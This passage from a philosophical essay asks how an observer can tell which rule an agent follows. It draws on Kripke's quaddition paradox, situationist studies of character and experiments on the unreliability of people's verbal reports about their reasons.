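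One of Parfit's examples is an egoist who takes some medicine, which Parfit thought was in no sense wrong. Hoesch and Sticker reply by changing the case so that the egoist has only a cold, and somebody comes in and explains that another person will die without the remaining medicine. The egoist would take it anyway. Hoesch and Sticker think the egoist's way of acting is defective even if nobody ever comes in, because the egoist is already disposed to let the other person die.

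Another example is a man who jumps into a fast-flowing river to save a child because he hopes for a reward. At least three maxims fit the rescue:

- Do whatever brings the best prospect of reward.
- Seek rewards, but never by violating anyone's rights.
- Save people in danger, whether or not there is a reward.

An observer on the bank would see the same rescue under all three maxims, but two hypothetical cases separate them. If there were no prospect of a reward, only a man with the last maxim would jump. If he could earn a reward by throwing a child into the river, only a man with the first maxim would do it. Hoesch and Sticker use the middle maxim to show that the rescuer could improve morally without becoming less likely to save the child.

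Describing the maxim too narrowly hides these differences. If the maxim is just "in this situation, jump in and save the child", the reward-seeker and the saint share the same maxim, because they chose the same act in the same situation. Hoesch and Sticker therefore keep the view that maxims are policies, since a policy implies what the person would have done if the incentives had been different.

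Describing a maxim too broadly can also mislead. "Keep your promises to friends" might mean that nothing else ever matters more. An agent who has promised to lend a friend money for luxuries will then do so even if this leaves a needy creditor unpaid. Or the maxim might have an unstated condition, "as long as no opposing moral goods are at stake", and so not cover this case. An observer who hears or infers only the short version can't predict whether the agent will lend the money.

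Parfit had the opposite worry, about policies that are too specific. He imagined a maxim of stealing wallets from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. A thief could will that everyone follow it, because it would almost never apply again. Hoesch and Sticker exclude such maxims by requiring that a permissible maxim mention only morally relevant features. That restriction may work for moral assessment, but it does not help to identify the thief's governing rule, because people can be guided by morally irrelevant features. If a thief did pick victims by the colour of their clothes, an observer could discover this only by watching what happened when the colour changed.

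### How broad people's dispositions are

Observers often test one case to predict others. If a shopkeeper refuses to cheat a child, people infer that he will not cheat on his taxes. That inference depends on whether people have broad dispositions, and psychologists have looked for evidence of them for about a century.

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave almost 11,000 American schoolchildren, most of them between 8 and 16, opportunities to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would know. They published the results in *Studies in the nature of character* (1928), written with colleagues. In one kind of test, the children handed in their answers to a set of questions, and the researchers secretly recorded them. The children later got their papers back with an answer key to mark their own work, and the researchers could see who had changed an answer. Other tests gave children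 the chance to peep when their eyes were supposed to be closed, exaggerate their athletic scores, or keep coins that were part of a puzzle.

The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, where 1 would mean that scores on one test perfectly predicted scores on the other and 0 would mean that they were no help. Children were much more consistent when the situation stayed the same. The correlation between copying from an answer key on one test and doing so on a similar test months later was nearly 0.8. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations rather than one general trait.

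In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) drew on this study and later experiments to argue that behaviour depends far more on circumstances than most people think. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry.

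Doris thought that people have stable dispositions, but narrow, or "local", ones. Metapsychology's review of *Lack of Character* gives "honest about returning excess change" and "honest on tax returns" as examples, in place of plain honesty. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, mentions a trait that appears only when a person is sailing in rough weather in certain company. If Doris is right, an observer can learn little from a counterfactual test except about cases very similar to the one tested. The parent's attitude to stealing boots, for example, would be weak evidence about umbrellas.

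It isn't clear how narrow a local trait is supposed to be. Doris allowed that people may behave more consistently towards friends than towards strangers, and counted friendship as a distinct situation. The review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that behaviour towards friends could also vary with mood or hurry, so stopping at friendship is arbitrary. Similarly, honesty about change might turn out to be honesty about change in small shops, or in small shops where the customer knows the owner. Lawyers have the same difficulty with the snail in *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

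*Character, global and local*, another paper by Webber, argues that the data support local traits only if a trait is just a link between a stimulus and a response. If traits are inclinations that can compete, a hurried student may have had a general inclination to help that lost to an inclination to be punctual. Similarly, a child who copied answers but left the coins alone looks inconsistent to a researcher measuring honesty, but may have followed one rule throughout, such as "never take what belongs to someone else". Low correlations are evidence against the rule the researcher had in mind, but a different broad rule could still fit.

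Defenders of broad traits mainly reply that single acts are poor measures. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions, just as a whole mathematics exam measures skill better than one question does. The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of *k* other tests at

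*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 and nine tests in each group, this gives a correlation of 0.73, so a child who cheated more than most on nine tests would probably cheat more than most on nine others.

Averaging helps much less in predicting a single new case. Under the same assumptions, an average of nine tests correlates with one further test at only 0.41. Even an average of infinitely many tests would correlate at only 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Doris made the related objection that people often care about one particular act. Parents hiring a babysitter want to know what the babysitter will do on Tuesday night, not on average. Defenders of aggregation have answered with simulated data in which people with very good averages seldom commit extremely bad acts. That would reassure the parents somewhat, but candidate rules often differ over ordinary acts,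 which this answer doesn't address.

An average is also weak evidence of which rule someone follows. Two children might each cheat on a third of their tests but follow different rules, one cheating whenever the teacher is out of the room and the other whenever the subject is arithmetic. To find the rules, an observer needs to keep a record of the individual tests and look at what the ones with cheating have in common.

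*Character and Consistency* suggests looking at cases where the situation does not already explain the behaviour. If almost everyone would be talkative at a party, one guest's talkativeness is not good evidence that the guest is outgoing. Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is unfavourable enough to the behaviour that the person's disposition explains it better than the situation does. Charging a fair price when cheating would be easy and profitable is diagnostic of honesty. However, a case can be diagnostic of a trait and still not separate two rules. If the parent steals the medicine at great personal risk, this shows a strong disposition to steal in such a case, but all four rules predicted the theft.

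### Practical limits of the test

People behave differently when they know somebody is watching. Time's *Cheater Children* reports an earlier study by May of 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched closely enough to make cheating almost impossible, 3 per cent of the children cheated anyway. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters took advantage. An observer who saw only the supervised exams would have learned very little about what the children would do unsupervised. This problem is acute in the Ring of Gyges case, because the shopkeeper must believe that nobody will find out what he does, yet the observer must find out. Hartshorne and May got around this by deceiving the children. Deception works only while the people being tested don't suspect anything, since a shopkeeper who thinks the child might be an inspector will charge a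 fair price whatever his rule is.

Testing can also change the disposition the observer wants to measure. Like Hare's learner driver, the parent may settle on a rule about free clinics only when the question comes up. The answer then describes the parent's rule from that moment on, but perhaps not the rule behind the theft. Mandle notes that Kant thought people could strengthen their commitment to virtue through practice. If they can, a shopkeeper who is tested with a series of temptations and resists them may be more honest at the end than at the beginning.

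An agent may also have more than one motive. Suppose the shopkeeper cares about both honesty and his reputation. Either motive might be enough to make him charge fairly, or he might need both. Two test cases can distinguish these possibilities. In one, he could overcharge a child without any risk to his reputation. In the other, he could openly raise the price of umbrellas when it rains, which he considers honest but which would annoy his customers.

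| What it takes to keep his price down | Ordinary sale to a child | Overcharging would be safe | Raising the umbrella price would be honest but unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | fair price | fair price | raises it |
| Reputation only | fair price | overcharges | keeps it down |
| Either is enough | fair price | fair price | keeps it down |
| Both are needed | fair price | overcharges | raises it |

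An observer who tests only the case where the shopkeeper can safely overcharge could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If he charges a fair price, he may still care about his reputation, and if he overcharges, he may still care about honesty. Testing both cases tells the observer which row describes the shopkeeper. But if either motive alone would make him charge a fair price, the results still do not show which one moved him when he served the child, or whether both did.

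The most common limit is that the informative case never comes up. Suppose a parent steals medicine to save a child's life, and an observer wants to know whether the parent would still steal it if a nearby clinic gave it away. Such a clinic may never open, and it would be wrong to endanger a child's life to test the parent. The observer has to use a milder case, such as whether the parent steals cough syrup that a clinic gives away, and assume that the parent treats the two alike. That assumption is itself a claim about how general the parent's rule is. Even an observer who could stage any case could test only a limited number of them. Saul Kripke argued that the agent's own dispositions are finite too, whereas a rule such as addition covers infinitely many cases.

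## Whether dispositions settle which rule is followed

Kripke's point about dispositions is part of a wider argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), about a problem he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke doubted that even knowing everything an agent had ever done or thought, and everything the agent was disposed to do, would settle which rule the agent follows.

His example is arithmetic. A student has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. A teacher now asks for 68 + 57, and the student answers 125. A sceptic tells the student that the right answer is 5, because the student has always used "plus" for another operation, quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition, with ⊕ as the symbol:

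*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum the student has done fits both operations. For example, 56 and 56 make 112 under either.

The sceptic questions whether the student's past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer to "68 plus 57", though he agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion wild and no doubt false. But he thought that if it is false, some fact about the student must make it false, and he asked what that fact could be.

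The same construction works for rules of conduct. If a parent's thefts of medicine fit "steal to save a life", they also fit "steal to save a life until the end of next year, and after that steal umbrellas". *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (Wright, 1984) uses Nelson Goodman's colour word "grue", which has a similar structure. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain date, or blue from then on. Until that date, anyone who calls only green things "green" is also calling only grue things "green".

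### What makes an answer right

If the student replies that "plus" stands for a procedure learned at school (write the numbers in columns, add each column and carry), the sceptic can reinterpret "carry". The student has used that word only finitely many times, so perhaps it meant carrying when both numbers are below 57 and writing 5 otherwise. Any instruction that explains "carry" will contain words that the sceptic can also reinterpret. Memories of examples don't help either because, as Wright points out, remembering what you would have said about the colour of a certain liqueur only adds one more case to a finite set.

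Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the sceptic is asking what makes it true that someone means addition, rather than how anyone could know it. His reason is that Kripke lets the student remember every past action, thought and sensation perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from missing evidence about what "plus" used to mean.

In Wright's account of the argument, Kripke's sceptic first settles where a fact about meaning would have to be, which is in the student's behaviour or mental life. The sceptic then imagines someone who knows everything about both. If even this person cannot justify any answer about what the student meant, there is no such fact. The student cannot escape by talking only about what "plus" means today, because tomorrow that will be a past meaning, and the student will remember everything relevant and still be unable to justify an answer.

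An observer who does not know whether the parent would walk past a free clinic lacks information that somebody else might have. But if Kripke's sceptic is right, no amount of information would show whether the parent follows the life-saving rule or the one that switches to umbrellas.

Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no fact about a person determines that "plus" means addition rather than quaddition. The second is that if no fact determines this, it is not true that the person means addition. Most replies reject the first premise by proposing a fact that does determine it. Kripke accepted the first premise and tried to show that people may still talk about meaning.

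### Objections to the dispositional answer

A disposition is the obvious candidate for the missing fact. On this view, students mean addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum, including for sums they have never done. A student who would say 125 is not following the version of quaddition that changes at 57. Likewise, the parent is not following the umbrella rule if they would also leave umbrellas alone next year.

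Kripke's finitude objection is that people's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that the student would die before reading them, so the student is not disposed to answer with their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it equals addition for every pair of numbers the student could handle and gives 5 for every other pair. The student's dispositions then fit both operations, just as the past sums did.

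The error objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly gets the carrying wrong and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine which operation she means, she means one that works like addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Similarly, suppose a parent accepts the last-resort rule but panics under pressure and steals without checking for a clinic. If the parent's rule is whatever the parent is disposed to do, it contains an exception for panic, and the parent has not broken it.

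Kripke also objected that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact, because they concern what the student will do, while a rule determines what the student should do to follow it. He wrote that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". Someone who means addition should answer 125, even if tiredness will make them give another number.

Philosophers disagree about how much this last objection adds. Some think that meaning something by a word puts a speaker under an obligation, which others deny. Boghossian takes the more modest view that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others. On this view, a theory might meet the objection by picking out exactly the dispositions to use a word correctly, without relying on the idea of correctness to do so. The normativity objection then largely depends on whether anyone can solve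 the problem of error.

### Dispositions under ideal conditions

Defenders of the dispositional answer usually count only what the agent would do under good conditions. This is reasonable in principle, because ordinary dispositions have similar restrictions. For example, a fragile glass may not break when dropped if it is packed in foam.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered the finitude objection with the example of a glass. A glass is fragile wherever somebody might strike it, even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The student's disposition to add might extend in the same way to numbers too large for the student to reach. Writing in 1989, Boghossian thought Kripke had not ruled this out, because scientists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if molecules met the ideal conditions. But he noted that not every idealisation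 is fair, since nobody would say a tortoise can overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had found a reason to reject Blackburn's answer by 2015. The glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri as it is here, but a student might need a brain the size of the universe to add the unreachable numbers. The student would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that does not show that the student has the potential to become world champion.

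Jared Warren proposed a more detailed theory in 2020. According to *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024), Warren deals with finitude by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. For example, the dispositions to add two digits, to carry and to move one column to the left might combine into a disposition that covers sums too long to finish. To deal with error, Warren counts only the answers that the student would give in the great majority of normal situations and would repeat after checking. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with the student's thinking. Warren describes these conditions without mentioning meaning, which avoids obvious circularity.

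The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a student could meet all of Warren's conditions and yet mean some variant of quaddition, and so be getting the answers wrong. Warren could reply that this is impossible, because on his theory meaning addition just is having the disposition. But he would then have to explain why the dispositions that leave out mistakes determine the meaning, rather than the wider set that includes them, a question Reiland attributes to Andrea Guardo. Answering that those dispositions are the correct ones would be circular, and it is hard to see what else he could say.

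Boghossian argues, on general grounds, that nobody will find suitable conditions, because almost anything can lead a person to believe almost anything, given the right background beliefs. In his example, Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. He might do so because he thinks magpies look like that, or because he trusts the Pope and believes the Pope has called this bird a magpie. To describe conditions in which Neil would call only magpies "magpies", a theorist has to exclude endless combinations of beliefs like these. That requires saying what the beliefs are about, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

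Describing a disposition may presuppose a rule. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, points out that a disposition links a type of stimulus to a type of response, so somebody needs a standard for what counts as the same stimulus or response. Wittgenstein noticed that even someone continuing the series "2, 2, 2" must know which marks count as the same figure. Reiland doubts that the problem extends from words to thoughts, since the mind probably does not follow a rule when it uses one mental symbol twice. But the problem does apply to an observer's records, because someone who notes that a parent has stolen twice has already decided that the two acts are of the same kind.

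### Simplicity and natural properties

Addition seems simpler than quaddition, so perhaps simplicity decides between them. Kripke replied that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses only if the hypotheses are about some matter of fact, and the sceptic denies that there is one here. Wright thinks this begs the question, because the sceptic set out to prove that there is no such fact and so cannot assume it. The finite amount of evidence also doesn't imply that every hypothesis consistent with it is equally reasonable. Goodman invented grue as a challenge to explain why people are right to expect green emeralds and not grue ones. Wright argues that Kripke's sceptic has not proved the case unless that challenge is hopeless.

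Wright makes a different objection to simplicity, that people do not normally work out what they mean by looking for the best explanation of their past sums. This is a good objection to simplicity as an account of self-knowledge, but an outside observer does have to infer the student's rule from something. Simplicity gives the observer a reason to believe one hypothesis over another, but it does not explain what would make that hypothesis true. The student could be following a complicated rule, and a preference for simple ones would then give the wrong answer.

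The philosopher David Lewis tried to supply the missing explanation in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anybody thinks about them. Things that share a natural property, such as electric charge, are alike in that respect, while an emerald that is grue today need not resemble a sapphire that is grue after the critical date. On his view, people have the beliefs and intentions that the best interpretation of them assigns, and more natural contents make an interpretation better, other things being equal. Naturalness therefore helps make it true that the student means addition, and is not only evidence for it.

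Lewis thought quaddition was less natural than addition, "worse by a disjunction", because it treats small and large numbers differently, though he did not think addition was perfectly natural either. If nothing about the student favours either operation, addition is the default. He allowed that people could intend to quadd, for instance to tease philosophers, but they would have to think or say something that fits quaddition better than addition. His solution also does not require the student to be disposed to add enormous numbers. Given such a sum, the student might put the homework aside and complain that it is too hard.

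The most serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Boghossian, is that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke's main example was arithmetic, and an account of what electrons have in common does not show that addition is more natural than quaddition.

Another objection is that people have no access to facts about naturalness and so cannot be guided by them. Reiland thinks this objection succeeds against a theory of language, because people use language deliberately, but not against a theory of what thoughts represent. The objection matters for finding an agent's governing rule because that rule has to guide the agent. Lewis can explain why "steal to save a life" describes the parent's intention better than the umbrella rule does, but this does not explain how the rule guides the parent's decision.

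### Primitive facts about meaning

Another possibility is that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact of its own kind, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, dispositions or sensations. Kripke called this reply desperate and the supposed state of mind mysterious. He could not see how a finite state could settle infinitely many answers.

Boghossian defends the view for the contents of thoughts, arguing that a fact can exist even if nobody can reduce it to other facts, and that Kripke gave no independent reason for rejecting such facts. People do have general thoughts, which cover endless cases, and calling this mysterious only restates the puzzle. Wright similarly doubts that people can always justify one kind of knowledge by appeal to another. If they had to, a sceptic could also challenge their claim to have seen rain yesterday.

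Boghossian himself raises the best objection. Neil reaches for his glass partly because he believes there is wine in it, so what he believes seems to help cause the movement. But if physics can in principle explain the movement completely, and the content of the belief cannot be reduced to anything physical, it is hard to see what the content contributes. An observer who explains the parent's theft by citing a primitive fact about the parent's rule faces the same difficulty.

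Boghossian later raised a problem about how rules guide people, which Reiland illustrates with a rule about email. Suppose someone intends to answer every email on receiving it. When an email arrives, they infer that it needs an answer now. If every inference involves following a rule of inference, they must also infer that this further rule applies, and so on forever. Nobody could then act on a rule, however well they understood it. Reiland suggests giving up the assumption that people follow a rule whenever they infer.

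### The community's practice

In his own solution, Kripke grants the sceptic that no fact about a person constitutes their meaning addition. He instead describes when people are entitled to say that somebody means it, and why saying so is useful. We say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. Answering 115 to 68 + 57 looks like a failure to carry, but answering 5 does not look like an attempt at addition. Saying what people mean is useful because we rely on them to act as others do. Somebody who wants five apples, for example, needs a grocer who counts as other people do. Kripke thinks that this practice makes sense only within a community, since for a person considered alone there is no difference between being right and seeming right.

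Boghossian doubts that the community is necessary for saying that Jones means addition. If I know that I am too drunk to add, I won't require Jones to agree with me. I will require only that he usually gives the sum, and that condition involves nobody but Jones. A whole community can also be wrong. If one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people. This counts against the stronger claim, made by some philosophers, that an answer is correct if the community agrees on it.

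Wright raises the most damaging objection. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how things are, so if there is no fact about what it means, there is no fact about whether it is true. This applies to all statements, including the sceptic's conclusion. It also applies to Kripke's account of when people may say "Jones means addition", because there would be no fact about which conditions they associate with that sentence.

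George Wilson reads the sceptic's argument as showing only that no standard fixes the meaning of a word in advance. He thinks there are facts about meaning, but that people settle them over time. The law of negligence developed somewhat like this, as later courts helped decide what the rule in *Donoghue v Stevenson* was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that the sceptic's challenge also applies to Wilson's account, since later uses of a word are finite and need interpreting too.

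### Ordinary and artificial alternatives

Whatever the right reply to Kripke, some underdetermination is much easier to reduce than his example suggests. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a parent's rule is to help only family or to help anyone. Strangers in need are common, and if the parent makes sacrifices to help several of them with nothing to gain, the observer can rule out the family-only rule.

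Artificial alternatives do not run out in this way. When the student answers 125, the observer can reject the version of quaddition that changes at 57, but versions that change at 1,000 or 1,001 still fit. After any finite number of sums, the rule could still change at any of the infinitely many numbers above the largest one the observer has tried.

Testing can eliminate artificial rules if the number of possible cases is finite. The earlier example with nine facts had 512 possible cases, and an observer who tested all of them would be left with one rule, however strange. But this works only because the example ignored everything else about a case, including its date. If dates count, the observer also has to consider rules that change at some future date.

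In practice, people ignore artificial rules unless they have specific evidence for one. A parent who planned to start stealing umbrellas on 1 January would presumably have a reason, such as a bet, and an observer could look for it. Similarly, Lewis holds that quaddition needs something positive in its favour. Ignoring artificial rules by default is sensible, but it does not help an observer choose among the four rules about stolen medicine, because none of them is artificial.

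The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp either. Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree, and real rules often contain cut-offs that look arbitrary to an observer. A shop may give refunds for thirty days and refuse them from the thirty-first. An observer who dismissed every rule with a time limit would get that shop's rule wrong.

### What it means to say that an agent follows a rule

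An observer can look for the same evidence of whether the parent would steal for a stranger, whichever reply to Kripke is right. The replies differ over what the observer is claiming when there is no more evidence to find.

If the parent's rule is a fact about the parent, a claim about which rule the parent follows is true or false whatever anyone can observe, so an observer could choose the rule that best fits all the evidence and still be wrong. A dispositionalist would add that someone who knew what the parent would do in every case, under the right conditions, would know the rule. If facts about rules are primitive, even that knowledge might not be enough, because two parents could have all the same dispositions and follow different rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian has argued that facts about meaning, if they are determinate at all, do not depend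 on other kinds of fact.

On Lewis's view, the claim that a parent follows a rule is true if the best interpretation of the parent includes that rule. Two rules can tie. Suppose the parent has never thought about stealing for strangers and might react either way. The family rule and the life-saving rule would then fit equally well, and neither is clearly more natural. There would be no further fact for the observer to discover, so an accurate report would include both rules.

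On Kripke's solution, the observer can call a rule the parent's because the parent has acted, often enough, as other people would expect of someone with that rule. The observer is not describing a hidden state of the parent. Other people can use the description to predict what the parent will do next, and withdraw it if the parent starts to act differently. But this makes it hard to distinguish a rule that governs an agent's choices from one that the choices merely fit. In Hare's example, the man who chose deliberately and the man who just felt like it made the same choice. If there is no fact about which rule either of them was following, the difference between them depends on what other people are entitled to say about them, not on what guided the choice.

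## Why a record of the agent's words does not settle the rule

An observer who cannot tell which rule the parent follows might ask. The parent may also have muttered something during the theft, or explained it to a friend the next day. An agent's verbal accompaniment is whatever the agent says, aloud or inwardly, before, during or after acting. Hare trusted conduct more than talk, but talk can cover more cases, since the parent can say in a sentence or two what they would do about umbrellas, strangers and free clinics. Even so, a complete record of the parent's words, including silent ones, would not settle which rule the parent follows, for several reasons. It helps to separate these reasons because an observer can do something about only some of them.

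### Acting without stating a rule

Agents often act without first considering a rule, so there may be no statement of the rule to record. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people cannot always consider a rule before they act intelligently. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. A parent might think hard about a rule on queueing, for example, when the rule that matters is about saving lives. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering a rule, then considering the right rule would need a still earlier one, about which rules to consider, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

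Ryle's regress shows only that some intelligent acts happen without the agent first stating a rule. People do sometimes consult rules, as a cook following a recipe does, and someone who acts in silence may still be following a rule, since Hare's drivers and trappers follow rules they cannot state.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, and that they attend to fewer of the steps as a task becomes automatic. In one experiment they describe, people learned pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. Most of them mentioned those links when asked, but people who had practised for ten extra trials did so less often. An observer who relies on what an agent says may therefore hear less about a rule as it becomes a habit.

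### What a stated rule leaves out

Suppose the parent says, "I steal to save a life." This does not rule out stealing for other reasons. If the parent instead says, "I steal only to save a life", the observer can reject the usefulness rule and the family rule, if the statement is true. But a parent with the last-resort rule could truthfully say the same thing, because people seldom list all their exceptions. For example, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch does not add "unless I am in hospital".

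Psychologists have seen similar omissions in the laboratory. In experiments Smoke published in 1932, people learned to pick out examples of a concept and then tried to describe it. Of those who could pick out the examples, 20 to 25 per cent gave a faulty description, "usually too inclusive", though almost all of this group could still draw two correct examples from memory. Ericsson and Simon point out that these people need not have had a precise rule they couldn't put into words, since remembering some examples might have been enough.

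Ericsson and Simon also describe a more direct way to measure what a stated rule leaves out. People who were learning a concept wrote down their current rule and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again using only what they had written, and strangers who had not taken part sorted them from the same written rules. The learners' second sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched the learners' first, so the learners had apparently known something at the time that they did not write down. All the sortings agreed well, though, so the omissions were fairly small.

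AI companies face this problem when they write documents describing how their language models (text-producing programs such as ChatGPT) should behave. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found contradictions and ambiguities in these documents. Where a document does not specify how to resolve a conflict between two values, models may resolve it differently, so someone who knew only the document could not predict what a particular model would do.

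### Words that need interpreting

However many words a rule contains, they still have to be interpreted. Kripke's sceptic would reinterpret any instruction, but ordinary vagueness is enough to make a rule's meaning uncertain. "Steal only to save a life" leaves unclear whether an illness that kills one child in a thousand puts a life at stake. If the parent thinks it does and steals, an observer who thinks it doesn't will believe the parent is breaking a rule that the parent is following.

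In an experiment that Verplanck reported in 1962, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded them for stating the correct rule, they stated it, or one that usually gave the same answers, on 92.8 per cent of trials, but they put the card in the correct pile on only 76.8 per cent. Verplanck concluded that the rules people stated did not control what they did.

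Ericsson and Simon think Dulany and O'Connell refuted this conclusion when they repeated the experiment a year later. The rules turned out to be ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards. When Dulany and O'Connell told new participants the rules, they misplaced cards just as often. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they said they would.

In the other half of Verplanck's experiment, the experimenters rewarded correct placement instead. People then placed about 72 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials. Guessing could explain the gap, because with two piles a guess is right half the time. Someone who knew the answer on 43.6 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest would also place about 72 per cent correctly. The two figures are therefore close to what we should expect from people who could state what they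 knew, and the gap need not mean that they knew more than they could say.

Before concluding that the parent's words and conduct conflict, an observer can apply the same check by giving the words to several other people and asking what they would do. If those people disagree, the apparent conflict may come from unclear wording.

### Insincere and mistaken reports

The parent has a good reason to claim the last-resort rule, because it is the easiest of the four to excuse. Suppose an observer thinks the four rules equally likely. Suppose also that nine in ten parents with the last-resort rule would claim it, and that three in ten of the others would too, to look better. If a parent then claims the rule, the probability that the parent has it rises from 25 to 50 per cent, which leaves the question open. An admission that the parent would also have stolen the football boots would be much stronger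 evidence, because few people would say that if it were false.

People can also be sincere but wrong about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers asked directly.

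In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were hints. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, might make a student think of the brand Tide. On average, the hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead they gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without a hint. The group's explanations therefore left out the effect of the hints, but we can't tell from the experiment which students' explanations were wrong.

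People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the extract. But 86 per cent of the students who read the description said it had increased the extract's impact.

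Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who give a reason are usually judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. They base this judgement on theories they share with the people around them, though it may feel like looking inward. If that is right, an outsider should be able to produce the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file about a woman applying to work as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the woman was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgements.

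| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. The participants' reports about the other three ratings were almost useless, but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, an observer would have gained nothing by asking these participants.

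Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor the experimenters varied may also have mattered less to a participant than some other factor.

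Something can also influence a choice without being part of the rule behind it. A shopper can follow the rule "choose the best-quality pair" and still be swayed by a pair's position when judging quality. The stockings experiment shows that such a shopper does not know why one pair seemed best, but not that the shopper had a different rule. An observer would still need to know about the effect of position, as well as the rule, to predict the next choice.

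### Choice blindness

Other experiments test whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they did not make. In the first, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out the switch on only 13 per cent of these trials. On most of the others they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that these explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in features such as certainty, emotion and level of detail.

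Johansson, Hall and colleagues related this work to Nisbett and Wilson's article in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). They thought psychologists had often cited the article but never followed it up with a research programme. Researchers have since used the method on moral opinions, which are closer to the parent's case. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few moments earlier.

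It is less certain that these people had lost track of their own views. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. People missed nearly 41 per cent of the changes. But when the researchers said they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating on only 3 per cent of trials.

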